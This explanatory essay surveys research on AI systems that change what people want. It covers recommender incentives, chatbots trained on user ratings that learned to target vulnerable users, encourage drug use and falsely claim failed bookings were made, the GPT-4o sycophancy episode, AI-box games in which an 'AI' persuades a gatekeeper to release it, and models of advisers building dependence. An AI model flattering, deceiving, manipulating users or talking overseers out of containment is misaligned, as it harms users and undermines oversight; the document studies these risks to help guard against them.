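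Carroll and colleagues argue that feeds trained by reinforcement learning maximise a sum very like this one, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. They also prove that the result doesn't depend on Bob's particular numbers. In a simple setting where a person can change once and can't change back, every policy that maximises the sum over a long enough horizon makes the change if the long-run average reward afterwards is higher than the best average available without it. A larger initial loss of reward only lengthens the horizon needed. If changing someone lost 1,000 points at first and then gained one extra point per step, it would make up the loss after about a thousand steps.

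Carroll and colleagues argue that the sum of these numbers can show Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if his reactions before and after the change are on the same scale. If the original Bob understood how the system worked, he could score the content at −10,000 to protect himself. The changed Bob could then score it at 10,000, and the model has no rule for deciding which of them to believe.

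### Whose wants should count

Developers could instead score every step by the wants Bob had at the start, but the result depends on when they measured those wants. If they did so before he became a conspiracy theorist, the system would leave him alone. If he already was one, the system would keep him one, and if he somehow drifted back to his earlier views, it would push him into conspiracy theories again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his wants again later may not help, because if the system has kept him in one state of mind, he will probably say he likes it. If the developers of the budget adviser first surveyed voters in year fifteen, they would find people who cared more about calm administration than about having a say, and they would train the system to keep voters that way.

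Even if an assistant always serves a person's initial wants, the person may not keep them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant encourages him to write, but he hates living as a poet once he becomes one. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

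Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards by which a system could judge its own actions. They say a system influences someone's wants if those wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

| Standard | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment (real-time reward) | The system changes Bob, because the changed Bob gives higher scores. |
| The person's wants at the end (final reward) | The system changes Bob even if it has only one step, because only the changed Bob's verdict counts. |
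| The person's wants at the start (initial reward) | Bad wants can become locked in, and Derek still becomes a poet. |
| The wants the person would have had without the system (natural shifts reward) | Derek still becomes a poet, and the system has no reason to help people reach better wants than they would have reached alone. |
| The person's wants at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop (constrained real-time reward) | The ban covers good teaching and therapy too, and in most of the examples it leaves only inaction. |
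| The person's next reaction (myopic reward) | The system serves clickbait and can't plan ahead. |
| One set of wants picked as the correct one (privileged reward) | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person into someone who doesn't hold it. |
| Every set of wants the person could come to have, each of which must rate the outcome at least as highly as inaction (ParetoUD) | Often only inaction passes, as it does with Bob. |

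Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closest to the second standard, final reward. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so an answer can score higher by winning the rater over.

The standards fail in two directions, and a second example with the same numbers as Bob's suggests why. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she'll be tired again. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let the feed convert Bob. Any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. To tell them apart, somebody has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

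A standard that uses more information, such as whether Diana's change came from an honest reminder or a lie, could still separate the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant. They also point out that people help friends whose wants are changing without having a general theory of how to do so, and that a system might likewise learn to make acceptable trade-offs without one.

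### Short horizons and hidden incentives

Changing Bob earns no reward until the third step, which suggests training systems to optimise only for the next reaction as a simple defence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how well that defence works. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself has caused. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and its data then includes fewer crashes. But a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making its users easier to predict, or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

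Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score, *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. With a short horizon, the incentive is still present but should not be revealed.

To test this, they used a game in which a learner chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the score in the next one. A learner that maximizes only its current-round score should therefore defect every time, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned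 to cooperate, although each learner's objective still covered only the current round. A learner that happened to cooperate got a higher score in the next round, which made it more likely to be copied.

Even without the copying, a standard algorithm called Q-learning ended up cooperating most of the time in three of five runs. Its consecutive choices tended to match, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the bonus for having cooperated the previous time.

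The researchers also simulated a news recommender, with users who became more interested in the topics they were shown and less likely to return if they didn't like what they saw. The recommenders trained with copying became accurate sooner, and their users' interests drifted faster and further. The experiment shows that a change in training method can increase the drift without anybody changing the performance measure. It can't show that news feeds change people, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so stronger systems may be more prone to it.

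A system trained with a longer horizon doesn't need the copying. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to tamper with simulated users' preferences. That simulation was also built so that exposure to opposing political views polarised its users.

Companies already do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a product and keep the one with the best metrics. A company might train each version of a chatbot one reply at a time, with no reward for later effects. If it then kept the version with the most loyal users after three months, its choice would still favour versions that had changed their users in ways that made them stay.

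Short horizons can also make influence worse. Clickbait earns an immediate click but erodes the user's trust, and a system optimized only for the next step doesn't account for that loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow influence time to earn reward, but also takes some of the harm into account. Shortening the horizon would therefore protect Bob, but not someone whom a single message could sway.

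### Learning to target vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for this kind of influence in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They trained it to produce more replies like the popular ones, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

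The experiments used four settings. In one, users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and asked for something like therapy. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. The other two covered advice on whether to try something harmful and questions about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming to have made bookings that had failed, and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

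In those first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the researchers therefore made only some users vulnerable. These users gave good ratings to replies that supported their harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Two users could describe almost the same problem and get opposite replies because the background notes called one of them gullible. The researchers report that the targeting persisted when they removed the direct statement that a user was gullible.

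This makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who read a random sample of a hundred conversations would expect only about two to involve vulnerable users.

The obvious weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes their findings less dependent on realistic simulation, because the method would still produce harm if only a few real users rewarded it. They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. The reply is fairly convincing about flattery and deception, since some real users very likely reward comforting lies. But nobody has measured how many real users are vulnerable in this way. The researchers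 chose the 2% figure, and a language model might act gullible more consistently than a gullible person would.

The experiment is weaker evidence that training rewards changing what people want. The users tempted by drugs already wanted them, and the chatbot learned to endorse that wish. The booking customers wanted a ticket throughout, though the model sometimes encouraged them to doubt the trip. The advice setting was closest to Bob's case. Undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to make them more likely to do it. Those users then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, too short for anything like the ministers' slow change. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the results were not significantly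 more harmful.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The following spring, some of the same behaviour appeared in a chatbot with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April.

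OpenAI blamed its training. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But according to an OpenAI post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes gave less weight to the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery under control. OpenAI had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

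OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, says that the company's offline tests missed the problem. Some human testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a trial preferred it to the old version. The company took their approval as a sign that the update was fine, although user approval had helped cause the problem.

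This case partly answers the objection about simulated users, because real people's ratings helped push a commercial model towards flattery. But OpenAI's account is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and it does not separately measure the new signal's contribution. It also does not show that users came to want anything different. They may have liked flattery all along, and many complained about it within days. Slower changes in what users wanted would probably have produced fewer complaints.

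OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If 2% of them were vulnerable in the way Williams and colleagues simulated, that would be 10 million people. An update that flattered only those users would have been much harder to notice than one that flattered everyone.

### When the reward is not the goal

Even if all of this is correct, a trained model might not aim at its reward. The diagram test and the theorem about one-time changes to people describe the policies that would score best, but a real system may learn different ones.

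Training can strengthen only behaviour that a model happens to try, which is a good objection to predictions of long, deliberate campaigns. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model tried new things only through random variation in its replies. Such variation will often produce a reply slightly more flattering than the last, but it will almost never produce a fifteen-year plan to make a finance ministry dependent, so training would have no such plan to reward. A system would need a goal of its own and some planning ability to find that strategy.

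Flattering replies are enough for the weak reading of the question, since small changes can add up over many rounds of ratings. But this process can stop wherever the next small step lowers the ratings. A planner is more likely to push people through a period they dislike, as the system does with Bob.

Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, in notes the user couldn't see. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often showed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. It rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the notes can't establish what the model was aiming at. But they suggest that an inspector could easily find no stated wish to gain ratings or influence in a system that manipulates people.

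### Changing the reward

Carey and colleagues' diagram suggests that designers can remedy this by removing the arrow from the influenced opinions to the score, even though they can't stop posts from influencing opinions. They can do so by rewarding the feed for the clicks that a model of the user's *original* opinions predicts, rather than the clicks the user actually makes. The feed would then gain nothing from the extra clicks of a user it had turned into a fanatic.

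The model of the original user must not reflect the feed's influence. If the designers trained it on people who had used the feed for months, it would predict the clicks of people the feed had already changed, and the feed would again have an incentive to change users. Carey and colleagues suggest learning the predictions from users who each see only one post, or assuming that one post doesn't affect the response to the next. They also warn that the feed could still change opinions through a proxy. For example, if anxious people hold more predictable opinions and the score still depends on anxiety in some other way, the feed could have a reason to make people anxious, which would change their opinions as a side effect.

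If the remedy works, the system becomes indifferent to changes in the user's opinions and doesn't try to prevent them. Krueger and colleagues think this indifference is often preferable, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But the remedy is still a version of the initial-reward standard, so it can lock in bad wants. A feed that keeps catering to the opinions someone held in 2020 may help preserve them, even though it isn't rewarded for preserving them.

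Krueger and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called context swapping, for the incentives their copying procedure revealed. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so any investment a learner made benefited the next learner instead. In the simple games, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels, except in some small populations where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the simulated news recommender. A company that wanted to use it on real people would also need many groups of users who didn't influence one another.

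Another approach keeps the users' ratings and tries to keep harmful examples out of training. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, and found that the therapy chatbot behaved almost as badly as before while doing better on safety tests. They also had a second language model remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and learned to talk customers out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Such filters seem to work best on conduct that an outsider can recognise as bad from one conversation. They would detect very little if an adviser made ministers slightly less inclined to choose for themselves.

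After the April update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training techniques and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery, and to add guardrails for honesty. These steps address overly agreeable replies, but they wouldn't necessarily protect people's willingness to decide for themselves, because a frank and honest reply can also leave people more willing to defer.

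Developers could also have the system rated by people it hasn't advised. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses as it can to a user's. For the budget adviser, people who had never read its reports could score them each month instead of the ministers. The adviser would then gain nothing by making the ministers easier to please, although it could still learn to write reports that impress newcomers. The panel would work best in the first few years. After fifteen years of budgets based on the system's advice, it might be hard to find anyone in the country whose idea of a good budget it hadn't influenced.

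## How an adviser that can only talk can gain control

The budget adviser has no authority to spend money. It only writes reports, which a minister can ignore. Such a system seems safe however capable it becomes and whatever its training rewarded, because its advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

### Oracles and the box

An oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions, and boxing is the practice of confining a system to such a channel. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered oracles in *Thinking inside the box* because the general problem of giving a superintelligent machine safe goals had turned out harder than expected. Boxing seems to avoid that problem, since a machine with bad goals can do little to pursue them without a network connection or machinery, but they found that even this narrow approach raised considerable difficulties. One weakness is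 that a persuasive oracle could talk its reader into acting for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, presented the disagreement in 2002 as a conversation between two people. One insists that he would never release a boxed AI, since "I can always just say no". The other replies that the AI "would make you want to let it out".

Yudkowsky then tried this on people who held the first view. In March 2002 he played the AI in a private text chat with Nathan Russell, who played a gatekeeper with the power to release it. In July he played the same game with David McFadzean. Each conversation had to last at least two hours, and if Yudkowsky failed to get out, he would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for much larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two.

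After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The person playing the AI can't offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. Neither player may reveal anything except the result, because Yudkowsky thought anyone who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them.

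The games suggest that a person who expects to hold out can be persuaded to give in during one conversation, even by a human opponent. A far more capable machine might be more persuasive. But without the transcripts, nobody else can tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds. The argument might have worked on a real guard, or it might have made sense only in a game, for instance if the gatekeeper thought a win for the AI would get the public to take the danger seriously. A guard who believed the world was at stake would also have more reason to refuse than one who stood to gain $10. Five games among people who chose to play aren't enough to estimate a success rate, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

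Each game also depends on a single decision, whereas the ministers would make thousands of small ones over fifteen years, none of which would feel like letting the AI out.

### How reliance grows

Oberman gives this slower process a mathematical form. He argues that people are free to ignore an adviser in any single exchange, but that safety has to last for a whole relationship, in which the share of advice they follow can drift. His model therefore treats reliance as a number, ε, between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.3, a person follows the advice in 30% of rounds and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each round the number changes:

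ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε_t + η(m_t) (1 − ε_t)

The first term is the reliance that remains after a fraction δ has faded. The second is what the adviser's latest message, m_t, adds. η(m_t) measures how strongly that message builds dependence, which varies between messages. The factor (1 − ε_t) is the room left for reliance to grow, so the same message adds less to someone who already relies heavily on the adviser. Suppose ε is 0.3, δ is 0.02 and the message has an η of 0.01. Then the old reliance fades to 0.294, the message adds 0.007, and the new reliance is 0.301. If the adviser kept sending messages with the same η, reliance would settle at η / (η + δ), which is one third.

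In each round the adviser sends one of two kinds of message. An ordinary answer is as helpful as possible and adds nothing to reliance. A dependence-building one is engaging but slightly less useful. It might flatter the user, for example, or leave out the working that would let her do without the adviser next time. The adviser's reward is the user's approval:

approval = q(m) + αε

Here q(m) is the approval that the message gets for its content, and α is the extra approval that the same message gets from a fully reliant user, who questions it less. A message that builds dependence lowers approval by c immediately but raises it slightly in every later round.

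Whether the investment pays depends on how much later approval counts. The model expresses this as a discount factor, γ, which is the present value of one point of approval in the next round. In Oberman's main example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, γ is 0.95 and reliance doesn't fade. An ordinary answer earns 1 point from a user with no reliance. Sending her one dependence-building message loses 0.1 and adds 0.01 to every later round. At a discount factor of 0.95, those later hundredths are together worth 0.19 now, so the message pays. At 0.90 they would be worth only 0.09, and it wouldn't. The general threshold is

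γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

which is about 0.909 here. Below it, the best policy is to give ordinary answers for ever.

Above it, the best policy builds dependence first and then stops. As the user's reliance grows, the gain from one more message shrinks to 0.19 × (1 − ε), which no longer covers the cost of 0.1 once ε passes about 0.47. If reliance doesn't fade, the general formula for this stopping level is

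ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

Reaching that point from zero takes 64 dependence-building messages in a row. The user's approval starts at 0.9, passes 1 in the twelfth round and ends at about 1.47. After discounting, the whole policy earns about 6% more than ordinary answers would. A company that watched only the ratings would see a small dip followed by a long improvement, and might reasonably conclude that the product was getting better.

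Putting other discount factors into the same formulas shows how much patience matters:

| Discount factor | Reliance at which building stops | Dependence-building messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | building never pays | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.97 | 0.69 | 117 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 |

Oberman concludes that a system can be harmless in a product with short sessions but build dependence in one with a long memory, even if its reward is the same in both. Developers who test a model only in brief conversations could therefore miss the problem.

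Economists have studied a similar pattern in addiction. In a 1988 model by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, past consumption builds up a habit that makes a person consume more later, and impatient people are more likely to become addicted. In Oberman's model, the danger comes from the adviser's patience, because the adviser does the planning and invests in the user's habit.

### What the user loses

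Suppose a student wants to work through her mathematics problems herself, and values doing each one at 1 and copying the solution at 0. Without an adviser, she would always do the work. In Oberman's example, both kinds of message direct the user to the easy option, so at a reliance of 0.47 the student would copy 47% of the time.

The model assumes that the adviser's advice will be harmful. The incentive to win approval explains why the adviser would make the student dependent on it, but not why it would then tell her to copy. Oberman also considers an adviser that always recommends what the user would have chosen alone. This adviser would leave the student as well off as she was without it, but he still counts her reliance as a loss of power, because if the advice turned bad, she would follow it 47% of the time.

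He defines a person's power as the value she can guarantee herself no matter what messages the adviser sends. This follows a view of freedom in which being at someone's mercy is a loss even if they are kind. He proves that, whatever her goals, this guaranteed value never rises as she relies more on the adviser, provided the adviser can recommend anything she could have done alone. The proof doesn't cover people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. For them, the calculated loss of power is too high.

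With a reliance of ε, the loss is at most ε / (1 − γ)². If γ is 0.9 and each round is worth between 0 and 1, the total value is at most 10. A reliance of 5% could reduce that total by as much as 5, because one bad round can spoil many later ones. The student would lose much less, since copying one solution doesn't stop her from working through the next problem.

### What a launch check, a cap and a memory reset can do

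Oberman proves that no check made only at launch can limit the later loss unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last. A developer might measure users' reliance before release, find it low, and approve an adviser that users later come to rely on. In Oberman's example, reliance could be zero on the day of the check and 0.47 after 64 rounds.

Inspecting individual messages for their effect on behaviour doesn't solve this. A message might praise the student for asking first but recommend what she was already about to do, and so change nothing that day. One version of the inspection compares each message's effect with the user's present reliance. Every message passes, because in the model a message can't move people further than they are already willing to follow. These results don't cover a regulator who measured reliance itself every six months and could act on the figure, and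 who might well notice the rise.

An external cap limits reliance on the adviser whatever happens in the conversations. For example, a law could require ministers to settle nine budget lines in ten before they see any advice. In the student's case, a 10% cap would limit her guaranteed loss to 10% of each round's value. The general bound is much weaker. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total value at stake is 20, but the formula allows a loss of 40 under a 10% cap, so the bound is informative only for caps below 5%. The adviser also still has a reason to build dependence up to the limit. The cap must stay outside the adviser's influence too, which is hard to arrange if the members of parliament who would vote on relaxing it take advice from the same system.

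A memory reset instead changes the adviser's incentive to build dependence. It returns reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds, so a message that builds dependence has to gain the adviser more than it loses within one session. In the main example, sending the message loses the adviser 0.1. The later gain, after discounting, is 0.097 if 14 rounds follow and 0.102 if 15 do. The best policy therefore never builds dependence in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones.

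Lengthening the session from 15 rounds to 16 makes little difference. In a 16-round session, only the first message can raise total approval by building dependence. It raises reliance to 0.01 and total approval by about 0.002, out of roughly 11, and it is doubtful that any real training process would pick up so small a gain. The safe length also depends heavily on the growth rate. If each message built dependence ten times as fast, building it would raise total approval in a session of three rounds.

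A more serious problem is that a user can keep her habit of consulting a chatbot after developers delete its memory of her. The theorem requires the person's reliance to return to zero. If she still trusts the adviser on Monday because it was useful on Friday, her reliance carries over, and a message sent in one session can earn approval in the next. Deleting the chatbot's memory might make it worse at flattering her in particular, but that is a different and smaller benefit. Oberman allows for a trusting user who starts each session with high reliance, and notes that the reset does nothing to limit her reliance within the session.

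None of these safeguards restores value already lost through the advice. Oberman proves this for the cap and the reset using a world with a good state and a bad state that nobody can leave. An old forest is a simple example, since people can fell it in a week but can't restore it. Suppose the adviser recommends felling every year, and a cap holds its influence at 5% a year. The chance that the forest is still standing after 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, even if everyone obeys the cap. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the expected loss seen from the first year is only about half of the forest's total value, because discounting gives late losses little weight, but the people alive in year 50 will probably have no forest. Resetting the minister's reliance at fixed intervals wouldn't help if the adviser could rebuild some of it each time, since every interval would bring another chance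 of felling.

This is a reason to install a cap or a reset at the beginning, although both have drawbacks. A cap blocks good advice as well as bad, and a reset removes the continuity that makes an assistant useful to someone with a long illness or a long project. Neither prevents the loss of skill. If the student has copied solutions for two years, she still won't be able to do the work herself, even if she becomes willing to try.

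### How much depends on the assumptions

Oberman's theorems apply to real advisers only to the extent that his assumptions are true of real people. The adviser's incentive to build dependence comes entirely from the assumption that reliance raises approval. In the example, a fully reliant user rates the same answer twice as highly as an independent user does. If full reliance raised ratings by less than about 53%, with the other numbers unchanged, building dependence would not benefit the adviser. Reliance could even lower approval, if people who had come to depend on a system were angrier when it let them down.

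To test this, researchers could give an adviser to a randomly chosen half of a group for several months and then ask everyone to rate the same set of answers. Comparing the ratings of heavy and light users wouldn't settle the question, since people who like a system's answers will use it more. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of reliance and familiarity, perhaps by giving some people a version designed to make them check its work.

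The model also assumes that people don't learn from bad advice. Their reliance depends on how strongly the messages build dependence, not on whether the advice was good. Oberman chose this assumption because he wanted guarantees that hold in the worst case. It is often wrong about people, since a student who failed an exam after copying half of her problems would probably notice. The assumption is more plausible for ministers, because the effects of a budget take years to appear and nobody sees the results of the budget that the country didn't adopt. Researchers could test it by recording how far people's reliance falls after an adviser makes a mistake they can see, and how soon it recovers.

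The main example leaves out fading reliance. If reliance faded by 5% each round, the threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, just above the example's discount factor, and the best policy would never build dependence. Data on how quickly people return to their own judgement after a break would therefore be especially useful.

A single number for reliance doesn't show which decisions people have given up or whether they could take them back, and this matters most for a handover. A minister might accept the adviser's figures for road repairs every time but never consult it on the defence budget. His average reliance could then be high even though he could take back every decision he had given up. Oberman calls the single number a caricature and expects similar results from other rules in which reliance grows towards a limit and fades. That may be right within each kind of decision, but it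 doesn't follow that reliance in small matters spreads to large ones. Testing that would require records that separate decisions by subject and by how easily people could reverse them.

There are no rival advisers in the model either. A second adviser would weaken the result if it pointed out the first one's mistakes or if users could switch to whichever they preferred. But competition can also encourage companies to lock in customers early. Oberman compares his adviser to firms whose customers find switching expensive. Such firms charge low prices to attract customers and raise prices later. Giving randomly chosen users easy access to a second adviser would show whether their reliance fell or was merely divided between the two.

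The user in the model wants the same things throughout, so the model can't show how people would come to want a handover. It shows how they might lose control through habit, but only by assuming that they can't decide to rely less on the adviser. Their reliance changes only through the adviser's messages and through fading over time, so the model doesn't test the claim that a person can always refuse. A real minister who noticed that he had stopped reading the alternatives could ask for them again, or stop using the adviser for a month. The most direct evidence on whether people can reduce their reliance would come from following those who try, and counting how many still decide for themselves a year later.

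## What social media shows, and where the comparison stops

Social media offers the longest record of people living with systems that learn from their reactions. Billions of people have used ranked feeds, many for more than a decade. Researchers have switched the ranking on and off and paid people to stay off the platforms. In 2026, juries began to hear evidence about what the companies knew.

People who compare social media with advanced AI argue that a system with a simple target changed its users, and that the users kept choosing it. They often combine three claims that have different levels of support. The evidence that feeds capture attention is strong, the evidence that they change what people want is mixed, and there is almost no evidence that they gain authority over people's decisions.

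### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a ranked feed, the system collects many candidate posts, some from accounts they follow and some from strangers. For each post, trained models predict how likely the person is to react in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

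The system then combines the predictions into one score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_n p_n

Each p is the predicted probability of a reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives it. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and negative feedback, such as muting the author, −74.

Suppose a friend's holiday photograph has a 20% chance of getting a like and a 1% chance of getting a reply. With those weights, it scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. An insulting post about a politician has only a 5% chance of a like but an 8% chance of a reply, and the formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight. The post also has a 0.5% chance of negative feedback, so it scores 0.025 + 1.08 − 0.37 = 0.735. It appears above the photograph, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph.

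The system shows the highest-scoring posts first and records what the user does with them. The company retrains its models on those records, so later predictions reflect behaviour that the feed has already influenced.

Each prediction concerns one user and one post, so the feed doesn't have to plan. Retraining the ranking and choosing between versions of it could still favour versions that change users, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. Only measurements on real people can show whether this has happened on social media.

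### Attention that people would rather keep

Ranking does increase use. Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in an independent experiment on the same platform, by then called X. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, they report randomly assigning 4,965 active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of engagement than those who stayed. This modest effect suggests that people would spend a good deal of time on these platforms even without ranking.

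People also read a good newspaper for longer than a bad one, so greater use doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. It matters more whether they would choose that much use on reflection. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), with about 2,000 American adults whose phones recorded how long they spent on social media and web browsing. For three weeks, they paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and for 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps therefore seems to build a habit that raises later use, and cutting back seems to weaken that habit.

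The researchers gave another group no money, only a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use. This group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People who already use an app exactly as much as they want have no reason to restrict themselves in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The exact share depends on the model, and people would presumably choose the remaining two thirds or so anyway.

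Oberman's model of a chatbot adviser lacks data of this kind. The figures show people's habit of looking at their phones fading over weeks once they had a reason to break it, but a habit of taking advice might fade at a different rate. Much also depends on how a product offers its limits. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, according to an internal document from the trial of the states' case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The adults in the experiment had volunteered for a study of their phone use, so they were probably more willing than most people to set limits.

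People can also keep using a product they wish didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, with real payments at stake. If everyone else stayed on, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have all the students, including themselves, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Students stayed partly because they didn't want to be the only ones to leave.

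This is the closest that social media users come to ceding control. Each student keeps the formal ability to reverse the decision by deleting the app. They would prefer to leave together, but they have no practical way to do it. The feed didn't have to change what anyone wanted for this to happen, and the same trap could form around an AI system that everyone uses because everyone else does.

### Whether feeds change what people want

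If a feed had reshaped its users until they wanted whatever it served, they would say they liked its choices. Milli and colleagues checked whether users did like them in a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

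The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Reading them made people feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Yet users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen for them. The ranking predicted people's reactions well but was poor at predicting what they said they wanted to see, so at least in politics their stated wants had not changed to match their behaviour. The survey measured how people felt just after reading a tweet, so it provides little evidence about whether the feed had a lasting effect on them.

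To test for lasting change, researchers have to alter people's feeds and wait. In the largest experiments of this kind, academics worked with Meta around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. The study had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect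 on attitudes.

The Meta experiments don't rule out that feeds change political opinions, although many people took the results as evidence against it. Gauthier and colleagues point out that almost everyone in the experiments had already used the ranked feed for years. If it had changed their opinions, and the change persisted, then removing the ranking would have no effect.

Researchers could test this on X because its users could choose between the two feeds in 2023. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could switch the ranking on for some people and off for others. Among the roughly 1,200 who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile.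 For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Among the 3,759 people who started with the ranked feed, switching it off had no comparable effect.

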